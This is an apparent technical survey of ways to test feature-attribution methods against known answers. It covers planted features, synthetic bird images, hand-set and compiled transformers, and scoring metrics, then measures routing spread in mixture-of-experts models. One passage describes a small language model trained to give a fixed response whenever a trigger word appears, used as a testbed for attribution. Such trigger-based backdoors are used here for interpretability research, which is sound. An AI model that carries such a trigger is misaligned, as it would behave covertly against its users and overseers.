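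They also applied the procedure to beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. Its attention weights determine how much each position in the text contributes to its summary of the text, and many researchers read such weights as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is weaker evidence against that reading than it seems, because the model computes attention over internal states that already combine each word with its neighbours, so it could pick up an article from the state of the word next to it. The procedure establishes which input words matter, but not where in the network their information ends up.

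A similar test would suit the mixture of experts for music skips. A researcher could replace the skip labels in the second half of each session with random ones and add a property to each song that matches its new label. Everything else about the sessions would be real, but an accurate model would have to rely on experts that receive this property. However, this would no longer be the model that Deezer wants to understand, because random labels remove the patterns that the original model learned.

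### Measuring importance by removing parts

A designer can make it possible to measure which features the model uses, instead of forcing it to use a particular one. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) includes images with missing parts in the training data, so that removing a part does not produce an off-distribution input.

FunnyBirds is a set of 50,000 training images and 500 test images of invented birds. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings, and each of the 50 species has its own combination of these parts. Software draws the birds, so it can redraw the same image without the beak, with an ordinary body where the beak would have been. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of them equal probability. Comparing a trained model's score for the species with and without the beak measures how important the beak is to the model.

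This measurement describes the actual model, whatever it has learned, so it avoids the problem with the two-image dataset. But, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, removing one part at a time assumes that each part acts separately. If a model can recognise a species from either its wings or its tail, removing just one may change little, making both look unimportant.

Such redundancy is common in FunnyBirds. The dataset has 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which give 2,592 possible birds, and its 50 species are a random sample of these. A species is expected to share its beak, tail and wings with only about 0.2 others, so these three parts usually identify it, and a model could ignore the eyes and feet. One of the tests in FunnyBirds accounts for this by listing every sufficient set of parts and comparing an attribution with the set it matches best.

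Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and attribution methods. All of them were weak at ranking the parts by measured importance, although they often identified the important areas. The methods' relative performance also varied with the type of network, so a result from one network may not apply to another. Most of the effort in this design goes into the drawing software, which can leave out a bird's beak more easily than anyone could produce a photograph of a real bird without one.

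### Setting the weights by hand

The most direct way to know what a model uses is to set its weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues did this after their two-image experiment, with a network that decides which colour covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a plain background.

For each pixel and each target colour, the network checks whether the red, green and blue values match. Each match gives 1 and each mismatch gives 0. Another neuron adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative number with 0, so only a complete match produces a 1. Later layers count the matches for each colour, and the last step turns the counts into probabilities. Suppose an image has 300 orange pixels and 200 blue ones. Every orange pixel raises the probability of orange, every blue pixel lowers it, and the background has no effect, so the correct attribution is known, including its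 sign. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, so it is not a trivial test for an attribution method.

Zhang and colleagues scored each method between 0 and 1 and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a gradual change from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real and baseline values. The method failed with a black baseline, a common default, but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. The multiplication explains much of this. When the baseline matches the background, the difference is zero for every background pixel, so the attribution is zero too. With a black baseline, the background pixels differ slightly from it and can receive credit. A photograph has no single true background colour to use as the baseline.

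DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but not the signs of their contributions. It passed when the test ignored signs and failed when the test considered positive or negative contributions separately. It sometimes gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. LIME, which first divides an image into segments and treats each one as a single feature, failed with the Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithm and passed with two others. Of those two, only SAM would still have passed with a stricter threshold of 0.6.

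A method that fails on a hand-set network does not work on every network, but one that passes may still fail on others. A hand-set network may also cause difficulties that trained networks do not. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of both problems in *XAI-Units*. They built small networks that each have one kind of behaviour, such as a feature that cancels another, and trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. On the cancellation task, the mean squared error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the hand-set networks and 0.060 for the trained ones. In the hand-set version, a cancellation reduces the gradient to zero, so gradient methods give neither feature any credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which makes it easier to detect.

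On most other tasks the methods did worse on the trained networks. These networks had not learned the tasks perfectly, so their true attributions may have differed from the planned ones, and the worse results may not reflect a weakness in the methods. The true attributions of the hand-set networks are known, which helped Lee and colleagues find a programming error. In one of their tasks, some features raise the scores of all classes equally and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. Six of the seven methods they ran had an error of zero on the hand-set version, but DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. The cause was a normalisation step that Captum, a widely used attribution library, applied in the wrong place. On the trained networks DeepLIFT's error was only 0.002, so a test on those alone would have missed the programming error.

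Even with hand-set weights, the correct attribution depends on a reference value, as the bank's attributions did. Lee and colleagues usually set this value to zero, so a method that uses the population average can score lower without being wrong.

Nobody can write a useful language model by hand, so for text the researchers trained a small one to give a fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions, one of which responds more reliably but is worse at other tasks. A method that deletes one word at a time placed all its attribution on the trigger word in the more reliable version, but only 8% in the other. Since the method and the trigger word were the same, the difference must come from what the two models learned. The 8% may therefore reflect the model more than the method.

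### Compiling a program into a transformer

For attribution to components, the designer needs to know what each part of the network does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of the paper's programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, one layer marks each letter as "x" or not, and one attention head averages the marks up to the current position. The model's other two blocks do nothing, so a correct attribution gives them zero.

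Compiled models are easy to tell apart from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own part of the network's memory. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more like trained models by training compressed versions. They could shrink the letter-counting model's memory from 14 numbers per position to 6 without losing accuracy. A model that sorts numbers also remained almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's. The original stored each number's destination as one of several categories, while the compressed model apparently stored it as a single quantity. This small amount of training was enough to invalidate the known answer. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

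Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use training to keep the model following the program. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers, each with a known circuit, the set of components that carries out the task. All but one of the circuits come from Tracr programs. During training, they run the model on one input but replace the output of a chosen component with its output on another input. The model must then give the answer that the program would give after the same replacement. For instance, if the input is "xaxa" but the marking layer's output is taken from a run on "aaaa", the answer should be 0 at every position.

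This alone does not stop components outside the circuit from doing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the outputs of those components and penalise any change in the model's answer. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model, and training usually takes between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor. Greater realism can change conclusions. In an earlier comparison on a few tasks, two methods for locating circuits performed about equally well, but one of them, ACDC, was clearly better on the InterpBench models.

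Some doubt remains about the circuits. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of a component outside the circuit with its average, the model's answer stayed the same, as intended, but replacing the output with zero sometimes changed the answer. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider replacement with zero unreliable. A component that always outputs the same value can be essential to the model without distinguishing one input from another. Whether it belongs in the correct attribution depends on whether the attribution is supposed to describe everything the model needs or only what distinguishes inputs.

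### When more than one answer is correct

A second problem is that the planted answer may not be the only correct one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network deleted, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as a sequence of logical steps in 536 different ways on average.

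They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the steps of each one when values were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in it.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this size experiment had exactly one. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

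These counts do not mean that every known circuit is arbitrary. Deleting the rest of the network shows that a circuit is sufficient, but not that the full network depends on it. InterpBench's training also requires that nothing outside the circuit affects the answer, and many of the 85 circuits might not meet that requirement. But Méloux and colleagues found several matches with the swapping test too, so showing that a network matches one program does not prove that no other program fits. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

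A test designer can accept any answer that meets the definition, as FunnyBirds does with its sufficient sets of parts. Or the designer can add a rule that selects one answer, such as the smallest sufficient subset, and apply the test only to methods designed to find that kind of answer. Otherwise the test may penalize a method for finding a correct circuit that the designer had not thought of.

### Checks before using the known answer

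Before scoring any attribution method, the designer should change each planted feature and check whether the trained model's output changes. If it never does, the model may not be using that feature. Features that can replace one another have to be changed together as well as separately, because the model may rely on one when the other is missing. In the two-image dataset, hiding the central object and then the edge object was enough to reveal the problem. The changed inputs should resemble something in the training data, which may mean adding examples with missing features before training, as in FunnyBirds.

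To search for shortcuts, the designer removes the planted feature from all the data and trains a new model on what is left. If the labels are random apart from the planted feature, this model should do no better than guessing. With Zhou and colleagues' procedure, its accuracy should stay below their bound. A higher accuracy means that something else reveals the label, possibly the removal itself. For example, cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole that a model can learn to recognise.

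Finally, the designer should repeat the training with different random seeds and run the interventions on every model. Zhou and colleagues did this for a version of the beer reviews in which only the articles in the first half matched the label. Their first model put all its attention on those articles. Over 11 training runs, however, the articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although every model was more than 97% accurate. If they had stopped after the first run, they would have concluded that attention works well as an attribution.

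## Scoring attributions against the known answer

Once a designer knows the correct attribution, they can score each method by how close it came. Researchers have proposed more than 400 measures of explanation quality, according to a review that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite. Two reasonable scores can rank the same methods in opposite orders, so the choice of score should depend on the kind of correct answer. An answer is binary if it only marks features as important or unimportant, and graded if it gives amounts. It is signed if it also shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

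### Binary answers

Zhang and colleagues scored attributions for their hand-set networks with soft versions of precision and recall, which accept attributions of any size. If a is a feature's attribution and g is its known answer, the formulas are:

soft precision = sum of |a × g| / sum of |a|  
soft recall = sum of |a × g| / sum of |g|  
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a method assigns four features attributions of 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2, and the correct attributions are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two important features receive 1.2 of the total absolute attribution of 1.8, so precision is 0.67. They should have received 2 in total, so recall is 0.60. Combining precision and recall gives an F1 of 0.63.

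Zhang and colleagues rescale attributions to lie between −1 and 1 so that recall cannot exceed 1. If we divide the four attributions by the largest, they become 1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.25. Precision is still 0.67, but recall rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.71, although the method has not changed. This kind of rescaling also makes recall sensitive to outliers. If one background pixel has ten times the attribution of any other pixel, recall can be at most 0.1.

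Soft precision does not depend on the scale of the attributions. It appears under other names, such as relevance mass accuracy in *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attributions on time series. It equals 1 even if all the attribution falls on a single important pixel, which helps when the model may use only some of the planted features. For images, Lee and colleagues count a three-pixel border around the object as part of it, to avoid penalizing methods that highlight edges.

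Soft precision depends on how much of the input is important. A uniform map, which gives every pixel the same value, scores 0.40 if the important area covers 40% of the image. SHAP placed 69% of its attribution in the altered areas of Zhou and colleagues' images, which is therefore only about 1.7 times what a uniform map would score.

Another approach is to choose a threshold and count every feature above it as a discovery. The false discovery rate is the share of discoveries that are unimportant, or one minus the precision. A threshold of 0.4 on the absolute values above gives three discoveries, one of them false, so the rate is 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 gives no false discoveries but misses an important feature. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) avoids choosing a single threshold by using every attribution value as a threshold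 in turn and measuring the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking scores about 0.05 if 5% of the time points are important.

Afchar and Hennequin could have scored their toy task in a similar way, since its answer is one expected expert per cluster. If the selection weights at a point are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 and the expected expert has the largest, that point could score 0.77, or 1 for a correct selection. The joint expert is the expected one for four of the eight clusters, so with clusters of equal size, a model that always selected it would be right at half the points. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be poor, even though random selection among the three experts would give 33%.

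### Graded and signed answers

For a graded answer, we can divide the absolute attributions by their sum and do the same with the answer, so that both become shares of 1. If e is a feature's share of the attribution and g its share of the answer, two common scores are:

overlap = sum of min(e, g)  
KL divergence = sum of g × ln(g / e)

A perfect attribution has an overlap of 1 and a KL divergence of 0. In the example, the attribution shares are 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11, and the correct shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The overlap is 0.67 and the KL divergence is 0.46.

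These scores can disagree sharply with each other and with soft precision. The table compares two other attributions with the same answer.

| Attribution shares | Soft precision | Overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The attribution in the top row identifies one important feature and no unimportant ones, while the one in the bottom row contains no information. Soft precision ranks the top row higher, KL divergence ranks the bottom row higher, and overlap gives both the same score. In practice, software adds a small constant to e to keep KL divergence finite, so the result depends on that constant.

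Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features. Without ties it is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose the correct order of four features is 1, 2, 3, 4 and a method ranks them 1, 4, 2, 3. The differences are 0, 2, 1 and 1, so D is 6 and the correlation is 0.4. This score suits a user who wants to know which features matter most, but it works badly when the correct answer is binary, because most features are then tied.

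If the amounts matter too, one option is to score attributions as *IG2* (2024) does, by their ordinary correlation with the exact Shapley values of a synthetic dataset. Doubling every attribution changes the mean squared error but not this correlation, so the error is the better choice when attributions are supposed to add up to the model's output.

For signed answers, Zhang and colleagues compare positive attributions with the features that raise the output, and negative attributions with those that lower it. Suppose the answer to the original example is 1, −1, 0, 0. The unsigned F1 is still 0.63, but precision and recall for negative contributions are both 0, because the only negative attribution falls on an unimportant feature. Overlap and KL divergence require non-negative numbers, so they can't detect this mistake unless we score each sign separately.

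| Known answer | Suitable scores | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Soft precision, false discovery rate, area under the precision-recall curve | A large important area makes any method look good |
| Graded | Overlap, KL divergence, rank correlation | Zeros dominate KL divergence, and ties lower rank correlation |
| Signed | Precision and recall for each sign, mean squared error | The sign can depend on the reference value |

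### One set of attributions, different winners

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on three kinds of data. Their images are black-and-white silhouettes of the FunnyBirds, and each time series records the distance from a silhouette's centre to successive points on its outline. For both, they measured the known answer by removing parts of the bird, as Hesse and colleagues did. The table gives the average scores of the six methods they ran on the images. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an important pixel gets more attribution than a randomly chosen pixel, so random attributions score 0.5.

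| Method | Overlap (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME is the worst method by overlap but the best by AUC and KL divergence. Its AUC is high because its segments separate the bird from the background, so the background gets little or no attribution. Its KL divergence is low because it spreads attribution over the bird, leaving few important pixels with a share near zero. But its low overlap shows that it divides the attribution wrongly among the bird's parts. A user could therefore choose LIME to check whether the model uses the bird, but could not rely on any of the six methods to tell whether it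 uses the beak or the tail.

The differences in overlap are also small compared with the variation between images. Integrated Gradients has an average overlap of 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.430. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, a standard deviation this large means that most images score close to 0 or 1 and few score near the average.

On the time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the series and observes the output, ranked first on all three scores, with an overlap of 0.522. KernelSHAP had the lowest overlap, at 0.007. It treated each time point as a separate feature, although a series can have up to 1,251 points and the known answer covers whole stretches.

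The tabular test shows how the definition of the answer can decide the winner. The label depends on whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

0.5 × sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx3/2)

Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and its correct importance is the change in the network's output when the feature falls by 0.01. The Gradient method reached an overlap of 0.980, compared with 0.784 for the next best method and 0.642 for Integrated Gradients. A change over such a small step is almost the same as a gradient, so we would expect the Gradient method to score highest.

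Integrated Gradients measures how much a feature contributes relative to a baseline, here zero. When x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, x1 is near the top of the sine curve, so a small change in it has little effect on the sum, and the same change in x2 has about three times the effect. Relative to zero, however, x1 contributes more than ten times as much as x2. Only one of these attributions passes the test, although both are correct.

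### Choices made before scoring

Studies often drop the sign of an attribution before scoring it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the absolute values of the Gradient method's attributions, and the other studies below also score absolute values. Their results therefore don't apply when the sign matters, such as when a loan applicant needs to know whether a feature helped or hurt.

Scoring a coarse map pixel by pixel can give a good method a low score. If an important part covers 64 pixels of a 256-pixel segment, a method that selects the right segment has a soft precision of only 0.25. A pixel-level map can also score too low because it can be finer than the FunnyBirds answer, which gives every pixel of a wing the same importance even if the network uses only the wing's edge. A fairer comparison would use the bird's parts as LIME's segments and add up the pixel-level attributions within each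 part.

A score can also be too forgiving of near misses. *XAI-TRIS*, by Clark and colleagues, includes the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the answer. They divide this by the longest possible distance in the image, about 89 pixels for their 64-by-64-pixel images, and subtract the result from 1. An attribution that lies entirely outside the object, 9 pixels from where it belongs, still scores 0.90, although its soft precision is 0.

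Many studies score only the inputs that the model classified correctly. *XAI-TRIS* scored an image only if every suitable model classified it correctly. This makes sense when the correct attribution comes from the data, because a model that misclassifies an input may have used the wrong features. But it leaves out the mistakes, which are what engineers most want to understand. Measuring the correct attribution on the model itself avoids this problem, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could use their time series model even though its classification F1 was only 0.63.

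Only one model was trained for each kind of data, so the standard deviations show how much scores vary between inputs, not between training runs. Another network might have produced a different ranking, particularly where the averages are close, as they are for overlap on the images.

### Comparison with maps that ignore the model

A score means little unless we know what a method with no access to the model would get. *XAI-TRIS* provides four such comparisons: random numbers, the input image, and the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. Clark and colleagues created one linear and three non-linear tasks by placing T-shaped and L-shaped figures on noisy backgrounds. In one of the non-linear tasks, the figures move and rotate. In another, both figures appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same or opposite brightness relative to the background.

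Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of model per task. Some of the backgrounds were smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, so pixels beside a figure can act as suppressors for those underneath it. Methods usually scored lower on these backgrounds than on unsmoothed noise. The Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods on the two non-linear tasks just described when the backgrounds were smoothed. Clark and colleagues warn that the moving figures were unusually conspicuous, because they had increased the contrast until the models reached at least 80% accuracy. This would have helped edge detectors such as the Laplace filter.

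In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether attributions follow information or visual prominence. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to create three training conditions. In the first, a pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative about the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. They trained 25 networks per condition, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points.

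The networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it. The probability that they rated a random dog photograph as more likely to show a dog than a random cat photograph was 0.92, but it fell to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both sets.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to each test photograph with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermark by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whatever the network had learned. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the attribution.

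The presence of the watermark explained between 42% and 72% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method and the conditions compared. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. For the Laplace filter, which does not use the network, the watermark's presence explained 39%.

This is strong evidence against using these methods to find out whether a feature is informative, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about the model. A network trained with the uninformative watermark may use its pixels to correct the image underneath, as the model in the suppressor example does with x2. The watermark's ratios were highest in networks trained without one, but it also disturbed their predictions, so some of that attribution may have been correct. But an engineer looking for a shortcut would see a bright watermark in every case and could not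 tell which networks had learned to rely on it.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the number coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low. The images looked the same, and the networks classified them about as well. But with two of the five methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area in all three conditions. Like Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP multiplies gradients by the difference from a baseline, here zero, so pixels with high values tend to get larger attributions. The study used the default settings, and a different baseline might weaken this effect.

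A second experiment, with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five methods attributed more to the lightness channel when images were brighter, whether or not brightness had been informative in training. The fifth, Deconvolution, reacted to the changes only when brightness had been informative, but it did not show this advantage in the watermark experiment.

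### A method tested on its author's benchmark

New attribution methods often come with a new test. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) proposes a method for tabular data and three tasks to evaluate it. The method adjusts the gradient for an input towards the directions in which the network's gradients usually point on the training data. It then multiplies each feature's adjusted gradient by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

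Each task has 20 features and three classes, and only five or six features affect the label. The known answer comes from the formula that generated the labels. Katakam compared five methods over four random seeds, each with new data and a new network, and scored only correctly classified inputs. Top-k precision is the share of the k truly most important features that the method also ranks in its top k, where k is five or six. The noise share is the proportion of attribution given to irrelevant features. Katakam did not include a random attribution, so the table adds the scores expected from one.

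| Task | Method | Rank correlation | Top-k precision | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| | Random | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sparse non-linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
| | SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| | Random | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
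| | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |
| | Random | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The random rows matter most for interpreting LIME's scores, which are close to the top on the linear task but only slightly better than chance on the interaction task. The rank correlations are better than they look because 15 features in the linear task tie with a true importance of zero. A method that orders the other five perfectly but gives the 15 slightly different attributions can reach a correlation of at most 0.76.

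AGOP-IxG has the lowest noise share on every task, but the tasks suit it. Their noise features are irrelevant for every input, and averaging gradients over the training data is a good way to filter out such features. The results show that the method works as designed, but not how well it would work with suppressors or with a feature that matters only for a few inputs.

The known answer may also differ from what the network uses. The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores, so training does not determine each score separately. The network's score for one class can therefore include features from the formulas for other classes, and a method that correctly reports those features will lose points.

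Katakam does report results less favourable to the new method. In a removal test on two real datasets, the new method ranked last of five on one and third on the other, although all the methods were close. It was also at least 350 times faster than SHAP, a result that doesn't depend on which answer counts as correct.

A more direct way to favour a method is to tune it on the known answer, which isn't possible with real data. For tests on *XAI-TRIS* images, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) chose the methods' settings to optimise the earth mover's score and then reported that score.

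### Which results recur

The most consistent result for images is that edges and brightness can explain much of what an attribution map shows. *XAI-TRIS* and the watermark study both found this, using different images and scores. But Clark, Wilming and Haufe worked on both, so a replication by another group would add more evidence than a third study of their own.

Rankings of methods do not carry over between tasks, metrics or types of data. LIME's rank changed between Katakam's tasks, and on the silhouettes it had the highest AUC but the lowest overlap. The Gradient method was nearly perfect on Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' tabular data but no better than chance by AUC on their images.

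Someone choosing a method for a particular model should therefore build a test that resembles the intended use, and choose the score and the rescaling rule before seeing any results. Every such test should include a random attribution as a baseline, and tests on images should also include an edge detector. If the chosen method does not clearly beat these baselines over several training runs, its rank does not matter.

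## Checking real data by the spread of attributions

On real data, we have no known answer to score attributions against, but we can still check their spread for signs of collapse. Afchar and Hennequin did this for their film and music models by looking at charts. Measuring the spread and writing down a prediction beforehand would make the check stricter, although it is still hard to tell what a given amount of spread implies about correctness.

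### Measuring how widely a model uses its experts

The check starts with a table showing, for each expert, the share of test inputs on which the model selects it and its mean selection weight. These can differ a lot. If one expert has a weight of 0.4 on every input and two others have 0.3 each, the model selects the first expert on 100% of inputs, but that expert's mean weight is only 0.4.

Entropy summarises either column in a single number. If p is an expert's share, the formulas are:

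entropy = −sum of p × ln(p)  
effective number of experts = exp(entropy)

Suppose the film model selects experts 1 to 4 on 3%, 30%, 33% and 34% of the items. The 34% for expert 4 is published, and the other shares are invented to fit the published finding that the model rarely selected expert 1. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.20 nats, and the effective number of experts is 3.3. This number can range from 1, when the model always selects the same expert, to 4, when it selects all four equally often.

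*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) instead defines the effective number as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which gives 3.2 here. The gap between the two formulas is wider when many experts have tiny shares. If one expert has 90% and ten others have 1% each, the entropy formula gives 1.7 and the squared formula gives 1.2. An effective number should therefore always be reported with its formula.

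The order of averaging and computing the entropy also matters. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) averages the weights over all inputs and then computes the entropy, which is zero if one expert gets all the weight. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, compute an effective number for each input and average the results, which shows how many experts share the weight on a typical input. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, report both kinds of measure, and the table shows why both are useful.

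| Behaviour of a model with four experts | Average per input | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The same expert gets all the weight on every input | 1 | 1 |
| A single expert gets all the weight, but each expert gets a quarter of the inputs | 1 | 4 |
| All four experts get equal weight on every input | 4 | 4 |

Attributions vary only in the middle row. The model in the bottom row uses all its experts but gives every input the same attribution, and the dataset figure alone does not show this.

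### Comparing groups of inputs with a prediction

The next step is to break the table down by groups of inputs. Suppose half of the film items belong to users with many ratings and half to users with few. The shares below are invented, and they average to the ones above.

| Users | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many ratings | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.8 |
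| Few ratings | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 2.8 |
| All | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 3.3 |

Both groups have the same effective number, so entropy alone cannot distinguish them. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) compares categories of text with the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it, we average the two groups' shares, take the KL divergence of each group from that average, and take the square root of the mean of the two divergences. The distance is 0 for groups with identical shares and 0.83 for groups with no expert in common. For these two groups, it is 0.41.

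These numbers test the attributions only when someone compares them with a prediction written down beforehand. For the film model, one could predict that expert 1 will have less than 10% of the items, because a model using only descriptions ranks films poorly. One could also predict that expert 2's share will be at least twice as high for users with many ratings, because it relies on the user's learned vector, which should be more accurate when learned from many ratings. The invented table would pass both tests. If a real table failed, either the attributions or the reasoning behind the prediction would be wrong, and a separate model trained on expert 2's inputs alone could help decide which.

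Predictions about groups are riskier for large language models, whose experts have no designated inputs. *RouterInterp* (2026) grouped the text features that predict when each expert is active. An expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters on average in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, and 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b. The experts' shares also changed little between types of text. A table can therefore be flat even when experts specialise in many small topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal states, which need not match human categories. For such a model, a flat table is weak evidence about whether the attributions are correct.

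### Wrong attributions with plenty of spread

A router is the part of a mixture of experts that sets the selection weights. A router that picks among four experts at random has an effective number of 4.0 over a large dataset, higher than the 3.3 in the film example, even though its choices don't depend on the input.

We can detect this router by running the same input twice and checking whether the selected expert changes. More generally, we can measure mutual information, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the selected expert. *DBES* (2026) notes that mutual information is low for a random router.

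But a router can depend entirely on the input and still be arbitrary. A hashing router uses a fixed rule to turn the input into a number, which determines the expert. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) describes a simple version for text, which divides each token's number by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick the expert (a token is a word or part of a word). With four experts, token 1,027 always goes to the expert numbered 3. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) also tried permanently assigning each token to a random expert before training. If four experts are used equally often, a hashing router has the highest possible mutual information, ln 4, because the input fully determines the expert.

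Breaking the table down by group identifies some hashing routers but not others. If the film model hashed the combination of user and film, every large group of users would have nearly equal shares, and the prediction about expert 2 would fail. But a router that hashes single words would produce differences between groups. For example, the expert that receives "the" would be used more in English text than in French text, which might look like specialisation in English.

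High accuracy does not rule out an arbitrary router either. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that fixed, randomly initialized routers can perform as well as trained ones or better. The experts in such a model learn from whatever inputs they receive. The router's selections correctly identify which expert processed each input, but they are not evidence that inputs sent to the same expert have anything in common.

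The check can also reject a correct attribution. If every skip really followed from the listener's last action, the correct attribution would have an effective number of 1, and the check would reject it.

| Router in a four-expert model | Effective number | Depends on the input | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an expert at random | 4.0 | No | Correct only by luck |
| Hashes the input | About 4.0 | Yes | Correct only by luck |
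| Always picks expert 1, whose features always suffice | 1.0 | No | Correct |
| Always picks expert 4, though smaller experts often suffice | 1.0 | No | Often wrong |

A model can predict well even when the spread is low. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz trained a model with seven experts to recognise four emotions from the words, speech and movements of people in recorded conversations. In one version, the effective number of experts per input averaged only 1.88. In the other, the three kinds of data could influence one another before they reached the experts, and the average rose to 3.25. Average accuracy was 66.5% for the first version and 67.8% for the second. That difference is small given that training runs of the first version alone ranged from 58.2% to 71.6%. The run with the least spread, 1.53 effective experts, was the most accurate run of its version.

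Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that using more experts did not help because the experts had not learned complementary skills. The evidence is limited, since they measured spread in only three runs of each version, and six runs of each were too few to rule out a gain of several percentage points. They also did not know the correct attributions, so the study shows only that greater spread does not always come with higher accuracy.

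### Spread that comes from the training penalty

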